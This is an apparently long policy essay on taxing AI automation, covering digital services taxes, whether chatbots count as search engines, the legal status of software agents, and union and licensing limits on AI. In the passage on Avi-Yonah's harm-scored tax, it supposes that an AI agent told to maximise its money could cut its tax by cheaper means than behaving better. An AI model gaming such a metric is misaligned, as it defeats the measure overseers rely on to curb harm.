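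If Parliament extended the British digital services tax to AI and kept the relief for low margins, a vendor that lost money on its British business would owe nothing, so the tax would lose one advantage of taxing revenue rather than profit.

### Finding the user

Both countries have to decide which revenue comes from their own users. The draft law in the UK government's *Digital services tax* assigned mixed revenue to British users to the extent that is "just and reasonable". If an advertiser pays £10,000 for a campaign and 30% of the views are in Britain, a group could reasonably treat £3,000 as British and owe £60 in tax.

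France has more specific rules. DGFiP's *Taxe sur certains services fournis par les grandes entreprises du secteur numérique* (2021), guidance from the French tax authority, treats users as in France when their device is there. Companies can establish this from the device's internet address, location data or customer accounts. The user's nationality does not matter. A marketplace sale counts if either the buyer or the seller is in France, and an advertisement counts if someone sees it on a device there.

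When an AI agent shops for a firm, the device's location is a poor guide to where the user is. If a bakery in Lyon orders flour through an agent on a server in Virginia, the machine that visits the marketplace is in Virginia. French officials could look at where the bakery is instead, since under the guidance the address of the business a user acts for counts as one clue among several.

In September 2025, France's constitutional court rejected Digital Classifieds France's claim that the country's digital services tax violated the principle of equality. According to KPMG's *France* (2025), the ruling upheld both the group-wide thresholds and the method of assigning revenue to France. An AI tax with the same structure would have a precedent in France, though courts in other countries could rule differently.

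### Receipts

British receipts have risen every year.

| Financial year | British receipts |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
| 2024–25 | £808 million |
| 2025–26 | £944 million |

The UK's digital services tax raised £944 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Only 32 companies paid it, up from 28 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). They paid an average of almost £30 million each. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had at first identified 101 groups that might have to pay, according to TaxWatch, a campaign group.

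The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) puts the cost of setting up the tax at £6.3 million and says that HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud. The government is judging its own tax, but the result is plausible because a tax on revenue has few deductions to manipulate and officials can watch a few dozen large groups closely. An automation tax on every firm that used an agent would have neither advantage.

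France expected €774 million from its digital services tax in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Tax Derided by Trump Is Backed by French Court* (2025). The forecast for 2026 was €881 million, but DGFiP's *Les recettes fiscales collectées au 1er semestre 2026* (2026) reports that receipts in the first half of the year were 2.5% lower than a year earlier.

### Shops, marketplaces and bundles

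Even when a law lists the taxable activities, it can treat similar sales differently. An online shop that sells its own headphones for £100 owes no British digital services tax on the sale. If another business sells the same headphones through the site and pays £15 in commission, the site owes 2% of the commission, or 30 pence. The buyer may not notice the difference. France also excludes ordinary online sales by companies that buy and resell goods.

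*DST18100*, a page of HMRC's manual on the digital services tax, describes a marketplace as a service that connects users who want something with other users who can provide it. By that description, a website where firms hire AI agents built by other companies would probably be a marketplace, and its operator would owe 2% of its commission. A vendor that sold the same kind of agent directly would owe nothing, although the clerk whose job is at risk would be in the same position.

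Bundles have caused more difficulty. The law firm CMS's *La décision Amazon Online* describes how Amazon persuaded the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down several parts of the official guidance in 2022. One part barred companies from artificially splitting packages that combine digital content with privileged access to a marketplace for a single price. The court held that selling two services together doesn't by itself prevent a company from treating them as independent. It took the same view of optional warehousing that earned sellers better terms on the marketplace.

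The same reasoning could apply to the accounting package that includes an AI agent. If France listed AI agents as a taxable activity, the software company could argue that the agent was independent of the rest of the package and that only the agent's share of the price was taxable.

British guidance in HMRC's *DST16600* covers websites with a search box that uses an outside company's technology to search the web. HMRC would typically treat the outside company as the provider of the search service, because it performs the search. By analogy, the AI vendor whose model does the work would be the provider of the agent, and the tax would apply to the $50 of tokens it sells to the software company instead of the $1,000 package. But the software company may write the agent's instructions and connect it to the customer's ledger, which is a larger contribution than displaying a search box.

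### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Someone who wants to know the tax rate on children's shoes can use a search engine and open a link, or ask a chatbot, which may search the web and write an answer. Britain's digital services tax covers search engines, but it is unclear whether it also covers the chatbot, because the law doesn't define "internet search engine".

HMRC's *DST16200* therefore relies on the ordinary meaning, which it describes as an online service whose "core purpose" is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. The results are usually "a list of links or other information". A chatbot's written answer could count as other information. The main obstacle to including a chatbot is its core purpose, since people also use it to write cover letters, fix code and practice French. A product sold mainly as a way to search the web would be easier to include.

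The other two activities on the list are no easier to apply to a chatbot. *Digital services tax* (2020), the part of Britain's Finance Act that created the tax, requires a social media service to promote interaction between users, but a person talking to a chatbot is not interacting with another user.

Other laws use wider definitions. Britain's Online Safety Act covers a service or function that lets people search more than one website or database (Mondaq). Ofcom, the regulator, treats a chatbot as a search service if it searches the internet, but many standalone chatbots fall outside the act (RPC, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, 2026). In the European Union, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026 (Priority Pixels, *ChatGPT Is Now Officially Designated as a Search Engine*, 2026). These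 decisions are about safety and transparency, and a search function may be enough to make a service risky without being its core purpose, so they don't settle what HMRC should tax.

The question affects revenue as well as fairness. ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* cites Ofcom figures showing 1.8 billion British visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 368 million in the same period of 2024. When Google puts an AI summary above its links, its advertising revenue remains subject to the tax because the summary is part of a search engine. If the same user asks ChatGPT instead, the revenue may fall outside the tax. Parliament can list taxed activities without defining the technology behind them, but the list can go out of date when a new technology performs an old activity.

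The vendor of an accounts agent that matches invoices owes no digital services tax on the subscription, because the agent is not a search engine, social network or marketplace.

### Who bore the cost

The largest platforms announced price increases soon after the taxes began. Amazon raised its fees to British marketplace sellers by 2% in September 2020, and two months later Google began adding a 2% charge to its bills for advertisements shown in Britain. Amazon's increase on the £15 headphone commission was 30 pence, the same as the tax.

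The government had aimed the tax at companies like Amazon, but Amazon's own sales were exempt. The tax therefore cost the independent seller 30 pence on a pair of headphones and cost Amazon nothing on a pair it sold itself.

But a charge on an invoice doesn't prove who bears a tax. An advertiser that used to spend £10,000 with Google could keep buying the same advertisements and pay £10,200. Or it could keep to its £10,000 budget, getting about £9,800 of advertising and paying a £200 charge. Google would then receive the same £10,000 as before and owe tax out of it, so Google would bear the cost. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how advertisers changed their bids. The government's review reports that some groups passed on part of the tax, but it gives no estimate of the share. It also shows that use of the taxed services grew, which it describes as inconclusive evidence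 about the tax's effects.

Maryland tried to prevent such charges. In 2021 it became the first American state to tax digital advertising, at rates that rise from 2.5% to 10% with a company's worldwide revenue, and it barred companies from passing the tax on as a separate line on the bill. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that this ban violated the companies' freedom of speech. A state trial judge struck down the tax itself in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that decision in 2023 because the companies had not first gone through the state's administrative process.

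One of the companies' arguments was that Maryland's tax violated the federal ban on discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce, because it applied to online advertisements but not to equivalent ones in newspapers or on billboards. A state could expect the same objection to a tax designed to fall on bookkeeping by online AI agents but not on bookkeeping by an accountant with a local office.

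### Tariffs and retreat

The thresholds that make these taxes cheap to administer also make them look like taxes on American companies, because most of the firms large enough to pay are American. Successive American governments have objected. *Amendement n° I-CF1827* (Cazeneuve, Cazenave and colleagues, 2025) proposed raising the French rate from 3% to 15% and the worldwide threshold from €750 million to €2 billion. This would have exempted smaller firms and concentrated the tax further on American companies. The finance committee adopted the amendment, but it did not become law.

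Canada was the first to back down. Its 3% digital services tax applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks on June 27, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax.

Britain has kept its digital services tax longer. In April 2026 Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain dropped the tax, which the Treasury defended as fair and proportionate (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). On June 26 Trump promised in a post to put a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, whatever trade deals it had signed (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The European Union had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before (Stan, *Trump threatens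 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). By August Britain was signaling that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026).

It is hard to know how seriously to take the threat. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's broadest tariffs in February 2026, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days, though a president can use other trade laws. For a country that exports a lot to the United States, even a small chance of a 100% tariff could outweigh £944 million a year.

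A foreign tax on AI vendors would probably provoke the same response, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Congress has more freedom than Parliament to tax these companies because an American tax would not provoke that response.

### Adding AI to the list

On September 21, 2026, 23 British campaign groups and other organizations, including the country's largest teaching union, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Their letter, which appears in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), says that Italy and Malaysia have already widened their taxes or raised the rates, and that France and Poland are considering doing so. Travers Smith's *Budget Tracker (2026)* (2026) lists 21 widely predicted measures that the government adopted in its October 28 budget, none of which changes the digital services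 tax.

The letter calls for the tax to cover "AI companies", but the existing list names kinds of service, not kinds of firm. Almost every large software company now sells something with AI in it. Parliament would have to name an activity instead, and its choice would determine who paid.

| Activity added to the list | Vendor of a general chatbot | Vendor of an accounts agent | Bookkeeping company that uses agents |
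|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users' questions with information from the internet | Taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| Selling access to an AI model | Taxed | Taxed only if the agent counts as access | Not taxed |
| Carrying out office tasks for business customers | Perhaps taxed | Taxed | Taxed, along with bookkeepers who employ clerks |

The first option updates the definition of a search engine. The second resembles H.R. 10044, which covers companies that sell access to a foundation model. The third doesn't mention AI, so a vendor could not avoid the tax by calling its product ordinary software. But it would tax a bookkeeping company with fifty human clerks at the same rate as one with fifty AI agents, unless the law distinguished between human and automated work.

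The thresholds would help with the last problem, because few bookkeeping companies earn £500 million a year. They would also exempt most small vendors that sell agents for particular trades. A large vendor might owe 2% on its agent while a smaller rival with an equally good agent owed nothing, and firms that wanted to replace clerks could switch to the rival.

As with the taxes on AI revenue, the tax would be the same whether or not the customer kept its clerk, whichever activity Parliament chose. This would also make it easy to collect, because HMRC would deal with a few dozen sellers and would never have to visit the customer's accounts office.

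The tax would also miss companies that build agents for themselves. HMRC's *DST31000* counts companies as users of a service, but not the provider, the other companies in its group or their employees at work. If a technology company built an accounts agent, gave it to its subsidiaries and dismissed their clerks, there would be no outside user and no revenue to tax.

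## Whether the law treats a software agent as a tool, an agent or a person

Taxes on sales miss companies that build agents for their own use, but a tax on the agent itself might reach them. Payroll tax works this way for people, since a company owes it because its clerk is legally an employee. Software has a legal status too, though judges and legislators have mostly settled it to decide who must honor a contract or pay for harm. They can treat software as a tool. They can treat it, or the company that supplies it, as an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person and can commit them to a deal. Or they can make it a legal person, which can hold rights and duties, own property and owe tax.

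### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, calls software that acts alone an "electronic agent". The *Maine Revised Statutes* define this as a program or other automated means that works independently to start a transaction or answer an electronic message, "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual". Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if nobody at either firm knew about it.

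Despite the name, an electronic agent is legally a tool. The drafters' official comments explain that whoever uses the tool is responsible for its results. If the accounts agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 100, the firm has ordered 1,000 boxes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, also treats a computer program as a tool, because only a person can be an agent.

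The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But a supplier cannot rely on an order from a firm's system if the firm could not reasonably have expected the system to place it and the supplier knew or should have known this. This exception might cover an order for 10,000 boxes from an office of twelve people.

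In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about fares for bereaved travelers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

A tax that used the definition of an electronic agent would be harder to avoid than one that tested for full autonomy, because the definition covers software that acts alone even "in part". An agent that matches invoices unaided would probably still qualify if a person had to approve the payments. The federal version of the definition, which USLegal's *Electronic Agent Law and Legal Definition* reproduces, requires only that nobody reviews the action when it happens, so an agent would still qualify if someone checked its work at the end of the month. But the definition also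 covers automatic email replies and the checkout page of every online shop. Contract law can use such a broad definition because its rules don't depend on whether software replaced anyone. A firm that orders paper has to pay for it whether a clerk, an agent, or a clerk with an agent placed the order.

### Could an AI agent be an employee?

Employment law does distinguish between kinds of workers. For federal payroll tax, the main question is whether the firm has the right to control what a worker does and how. Officials and judges weigh many factors in this control test, and no single one is decisive. The table applies some of the usual factors to the clerk, the accounts agent and an ordinary spreadsheet.

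| Factor | Clerk | Accounts agent | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm decides how to do the work | Yes | Yes, through its instructions | Yes |
| The firm provides the tools and accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The work is a regular part of the business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The arrangement has no fixed end | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Can take other clients and risk a loss | No | No, though its vendor can | No |
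| Receives wages and benefits | Yes | No | No |

The control test is meant to separate employees from independent contractors, such as a plumber who comes to fix a leak. By that test, a software agent resembles a clerk in everything except pay, but so does a spreadsheet, because a firm controls its software more completely than it controls any employee. If Congress applied the test to software, greater autonomy would make an agent look less like an employee, so an agent that chose its own methods would be more likely to escape payroll tax than a spreadsheet would.

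California uses a stricter rule, the ABC test, for most purposes, and many other states use a version of it for unemployment insurance. A worker is an employee unless the firm proves all three of the following:

- (A) the worker is free from the firm's control;
- (B) the work is outside the firm's usual business;
- (C) the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

An accounting company could prove none of these about its accounts agent. A bakery could prove only that bookkeeping is outside its usual business, which isn't enough.

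But neither firm would owe payroll tax, because the tax laws are written for human workers. California's law covers a person who provides labor or services for remuneration, and the main federal definition of an employee covers an "individual". To extend the federal tax to agents, Congress would have to delete that word and also assign the agent a notional salary, as Oberson proposes, because the agent receives no wages.

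### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law has produced a test that comes closer to what a tax would need. Workday sells human resources software, including AI tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at firms that used its tools and getting none, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Because the employers had turned him down, he had to explain why their software vendor should be liable.

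Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected this because an agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the job postings himself. He also argued that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and a 1984 appeals court decision held that an agent can be liable when an employer delegates traditional employer functions to it. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Judge Lin applied that rule in July 2024, finding that rejecting applicants is a traditional employer function and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday.

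Workday replied that it only supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. Judge Lin disagreed because, as Mobley described it, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than applying criteria "in a rote way." Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains that she contrasted the software with spreadsheets and email, which do not count as agents because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. She also noted that one rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

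Part of her reason was to avoid a gap in the law. Suppose a vendor secretly designed its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers didn't know. If the vendor could not be an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The agent in this theory is Workday, the company. The software itself still owes nothing, as in contract law.

The 2024 order decided only that Mobley's allegations would be legally sufficient if true. In May 2025 Judge Lin let him invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported him. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump has since told the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory, under which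 a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Mobley's suit relies on that theory, but private plaintiffs can sue without the agency's support. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't.

In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Lawyers on Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* note that she rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under that law unless its customer was also liable. Workday says its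 tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

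### Using the delegation test for tax

Congress could adapt Judge Lin's test by taxing software when a firm has delegated to it a function that employees traditionally performed. A firm could not settle the matter by calling the product a tool, and the 1:50 a.m. email suggests a way to detect token approvals. If a log shows that a manager approved 4,300 invoice matches in twenty minutes, or more than three a second, officials could reasonably conclude that the manager read none of them. (The firm could program its system to space out the clicks.)

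Distinguishing rote software from software that takes part in decisions would cause more trouble, because much of a clerk's work is rote. A script that matches invoices to orders by number only applies the firm's criteria, as a spreadsheet does, so it could replace the clerk and still fall outside the tax. The tax would cover an agent that decides which late payers should get a reminder, even if the clerk kept the rest of the job.

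Judge Lin wanted the same rule to apply to a rejection by software and a rejection by a recruiter, whether or not the recruiter still had a job. She wrote that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". A tax on automated labor, by contrast, needs different rules for the two.

The evidence would also be hard to gather. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It argues that each customer enables and configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. By its count, 112 of the employers in the applicants' declarations had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. This is only one side's account, but if the count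 is right, a tax on every firm that bought the software would have charged more than four employers that had not enabled those features for each one that had.

Epstein Becker Green suggests that vendors may be able to limit their liability by making sure employers keep control of how they use the tools. Firms that wanted to avoid tax would be advised to do the same.

### Electronic persons

Legislators could make the software itself a legal person instead of looking for a person behind it. The European Parliament considered this in 2017, along with a robot tax. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the academic interest in taxing AI to a report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Her report proposed examining a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for using and maintaining them, to fund support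 and retraining for displaced workers. Bill Gates endorsed a robot tax in response to this report.

The resolution that the Parliament passed on February 16, 2017 dropped the tax but kept the retraining and a suggestion that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament cannot propose European laws, so it could only ask the European Commission to consider the idea.

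More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They argued that a robot with the same kind of status as a human being would also have human rights, including a right to be paid. Nor could it have the same kind of status as a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it. They also thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. That last point has become less convincing, but the legal ones don't depend on how capable the software is. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid paying for the harm their robots caused.

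The European Parliament had changed its position by October 2020, when it passed a resolution on AI liability that described AI systems as having no legal personality. Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property, including bank accounts. Laws like these don't prevent a company from putting its AI into a subsidiary, since the subsidiary would be the legal person.

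### A company for each AI

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors want to combine legal personhood for AI with a corporate shell. The AI itself would owe tax on its income, and a separate company with no other assets would hold it.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues would tax only autonomous AI, so they need to define it. The lawyer Lucas de Lima Carvalho had proposed a definition that excludes any AI whose owner profits from it and can switch it off. That would exclude every commercial product, including ChatGPT, so they drop that exclusion. They count an AI as autonomous if neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do, because it learns from experience. Their definition covers the accounts agent whether or not a clerk works alongside it, but excludes a predictable script that takes over a clerk's entire job.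 An owner might argue that a model falls outside the definition because it no longer learns once it is on sale.

The owner would have a strong reason to create the shell, because without it the owner would have unlimited liability for everything the AI did, even if the owner had not been careless. Companies have put asbestos businesses into separate subsidiaries for similar reasons. Each AI's tax rate would then rise with its score on an index of harm, based on measures such as how often it makes false statements about people or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would calculate the score and the Internal Revenue Service would audit it, though Avi-Yonah told Michigan Law that he would prefer an outside agency to do the scoring.

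The tax is meant to change how companies build AI, and ideally it would raise nothing because the harm would stop. The authors distinguish their plan from taxes meant to help displaced workers. But Avi-Yonah counts displacement among AI's harms in the interview, so a score could in principle include job losses. Someone would then have to measure how many jobs each AI had eliminated.

Their defense of AI personhood rests partly on the history of American corporations, which acquired their legal powers gradually. Early corporations could own land and sign contracts, but at various times in the nineteenth century they could not commit crimes or own other companies. Congress could therefore give an AI only the legal capacity to owe tax. This is a good answer to the worry that an electronic person would need human rights.

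Avi-Yonah's example in the interview is less convincing. In it, an AI has its own bank account and an instruction to maximize the money in it by all lawful means. Causing harm would raise its tax, so the AI would avoid doing harm. But tax avoidance is also lawful, and an agent able to understand its harm score could probably find cheaper ways to lower its tax than behaving better.

Oberson reaches a similar conclusion from a different principle, that people should be taxed according to their ability to pay. He argues that an AI's "electronic ability to pay" could emerge, separate from its owner's. The law could then make an AI a taxpayer without making it a person for any other purpose. He replies in Transformer to people who call this science fiction that a company is also a fiction that legislators created.

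Christina Dimitropoulou, who has written a book on robot taxation, thinks the administrative burden of treating AI as a person for tax purposes only would outweigh the benefit. She also argues that the international tax treaty rules that already make this kind of income hard to tax would apply to the new taxpayer too.

### Moving income into and out of the shell

An owner that controls a shell company can set the prices the two charge each other, and so choose where the profit appears. Suppose the vendor of the $25,000 accounts agent puts it in a shell, which spends $15,000 on servers and support and also pays the vendor a license fee for the AI model. The paper gives no tax rates, so suppose the agent's harm score sets its rate at 30%, while the vendor pays the normal 21%.

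| License fee | Agent's profit | Tax on the agent | Parent's tax on the fee | Total | Total if the parent runs at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $3,000 | none | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $1,050 | $2,550 | $1,500 |
| $10,000 | none | none | $2,100 | $2,100 | none |

A fee of $10,000 removes the extra tax for harm completely, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

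Income can also move the other way. If the agent had a good score and a 10% tax rate, a profitable parent could supply the servers and support for free. The agent's profit would rise by $15,000 and its tax by $1,500, while the parent's tax would fall by $3,150.

The Internal Revenue Service can correct such prices to what unrelated companies would have charged. This is difficult when the parent has never licensed the model to anyone else, because there is no outside price to compare. Avi-Yonah cites technology companies' long record of shifting profits as a reason not to rely on the corporate tax, but his shell would give them one more place to shift profits to or from. He and his co-authors would have the countries where an AI's users live collect the tax, but those countries would still need to determine how much profit the AI has.

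License fees also weaken the liability rule. If the shell pays out all its profit in fees, people harmed by the AI can sue the shell but will collect little, which is close to what critics of electronic persons feared.

Congress could instead tax the shell's revenue, which would make the license fee irrelevant. That would be an ordinary tax on AI sales, which doesn't require a shell. The shell might still help by keeping AI revenue in separate accounts, though the vendor would decide how much of a bundle's price to credit to the shell.

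None of this applies to the firm that saved the clerk's salary. A company might build an accounts agent for its own use that costs $6,000 a year to run. It could put the agent in a shell company and pay the shell exactly that amount. The agent would have no profit to tax, and the company would keep the whole $58,590 it saved by dismissing the clerk.

A notional salary would be harder to manipulate, because the law would set the amount regardless of what the company paid the shell. But the agent's only money would come from the company, so the government could collect the clerk's $9,180 in payroll tax by billing the company directly.

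## Professional rules and union contracts that allow AI as an aid but not a replacement

Charging a company for the payroll tax lost on a clerk makes sense only if someone has established that software replaced the clerk. Regulators and unions in a few occupations avoid having to establish this by deciding in advance, one job at a time, what AI may do and what only a person may do.

### Therapy in Illinois

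Illinois drew such a line for psychotherapy on August 1, 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* divides the work into three kinds.

| Kind of work | Examples | May AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Scheduling, billing, insurance claims, messages about logistics | Yes |
| Supplementary support | Keeping therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymized data, finding referrals | Yes, but the client must consent in writing if AI works on a recorded or transcribed session |
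| Therapeutic communication | Discussing a client's feelings, giving advice or reassurance, agreeing on goals | Not with clients |

A therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect a client's emotions or mental state. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but a hurried therapist could approve one without reading it.

The ban on AI talking to clients is harder to get around, because software can't shorten a therapist's hour with a client. Suppose each therapist at a clinic spends 25 hours a week with clients and 10 on notes, billing and scheduling. If AI took over those 10 hours and the therapists spent them with clients, five therapists could see as many people as seven did before, but four would have to work longer weeks. So even under this law a clinic could employ fewer therapists, but the ban limits how many it could cut.

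The therapist stays fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. The law also applies to companies that offer AI therapy directly to the public in Illinois. After a hearing, the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done.

Enforcement depends on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, which adds that one provider, Ash Therapy, blocked users in Illinois until the law's requirements were clearer. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, but it defines therapy by its purpose, which includes improving someone's mental health. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers a general chatbot that comforts a lonely user.

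The law's stated purpose is to protect consumers. The state licensing department's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025) also mentions jobs, but only those of licensed providers. The law does not protect a clinic billing clerk's job, because it allows AI to do billing.

California has had a comparable rule for health insurers since January 2025. An insurer's software may approve a treatment, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change one on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The rule protects patients from automated refusals, but it does less to protect the jobs of the people who review requests, since an insurer can automate every approval.

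### Screenwriters

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, won its first contract terms on AI in 2023 after a strike. The terms, listed in WGA's *Know Your Rights*, don't stop a studio from generating a script with AI, but they remove much of the incentive to do so.

Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the AI terms in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, it could generate a poor script with AI and pay a writer $40,000 to fix it. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, so the studio must treat the person who fixes the script as its first writer and pay $100,000. It must also tell the writer that the material came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it.

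These terms protect the fee for each script but not the number of writers. If AI lets one writer do the work of two, the studio can hire one. A separate clause, which doesn't mention AI, addresses staffing more directly by requiring some television shows to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series. Under the contract that took effect in May 2026, which WGA summarizes, this requirement will cover more pay-TV and streaming shows from January 2027. The new contract keeps the 2023 AI terms until May 2030 and adds one requirement, that a company notify the union if it licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system.

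### Actors

A generated character can fill a role without any actor, so the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has gone further. Its 2025 contract for commercials, summarized by SAG-AFTRA (2025), defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that gives the clear impression of a human performer, isn't recognizable as any particular one, and doesn't have a human voice. (The contract treats a digital replica of a real actor separately, and the actor generally earns at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial that uses it.)

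Under this contract, employers already pay a levy for using AI in place of people. A producer who puts a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human actor owes the actors' benefit funds 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual benefit contributions. With a $1,000 session fee and the standard 23.5% contribution rate, that is about $1,850, before any fees for showing the commercial. If no human appears on camera, the producer has to bargain with the union over the amount. The contract also bars producers from using synthetic performers mainly to save money, and a producer who does owes everything a human would have earned in the role.

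Because the money goes to a fund, nobody has to work out which actor lost the part. This works even when the firm never hired anyone, since the role is in the script whether or not anyone auditions for it.

In the 2026 film and television talks, the union wanted a larger fee, which people in the industry called the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to Fortune (2026), the fee was meant to make synthetic performers cost as much as real ones. The studios refused. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called the fee a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

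The two sides agreed on a test instead, in a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The studios state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. The union can take suspected violations to arbitration, where damages may exceed what the actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

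TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, considers the uncertainty a deterrent. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a studio would have to fit into its shooting schedule.

The rejected fee would have applied nearly the same test. If an actor costs $50,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000, a $50,000 fee raises the synthetic performer's cost to $55,000. A studio would then choose it only if it was worth at least $5,000 more to the film than the actor. The studio would risk its own money on that judgment, and no arbitrator would have to interpret a phrase.

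### Cranes on the East and Gulf coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its *Master Contract* with USMX, the port employers' alliance, dates from March 2025 and runs until September 2030. The contract bars fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". It also bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers off ships.

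The definition of full automation is weak by itself, because one person watching forty cranes on a screen counts as human interaction. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, the cranes that stack containers in the yard already make part of each movement on their own. Workers lift and place the containers by video feed, so an employer can assign several cranes to one worker (Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*).

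The contract requires at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time. The Port of Virginia reportedly plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes, which would need 36 operators at those times, compared with nine if each person ran four. Cranes already in use keep their current staffing, and local negotiators set the number of operators for times when the terminal is serving only ships.

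Employers must also get new technology approved before they buy it. They notify the union, say how many people the equipment will need and what new work it will create, and then negotiate. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, which can take seven months or more.

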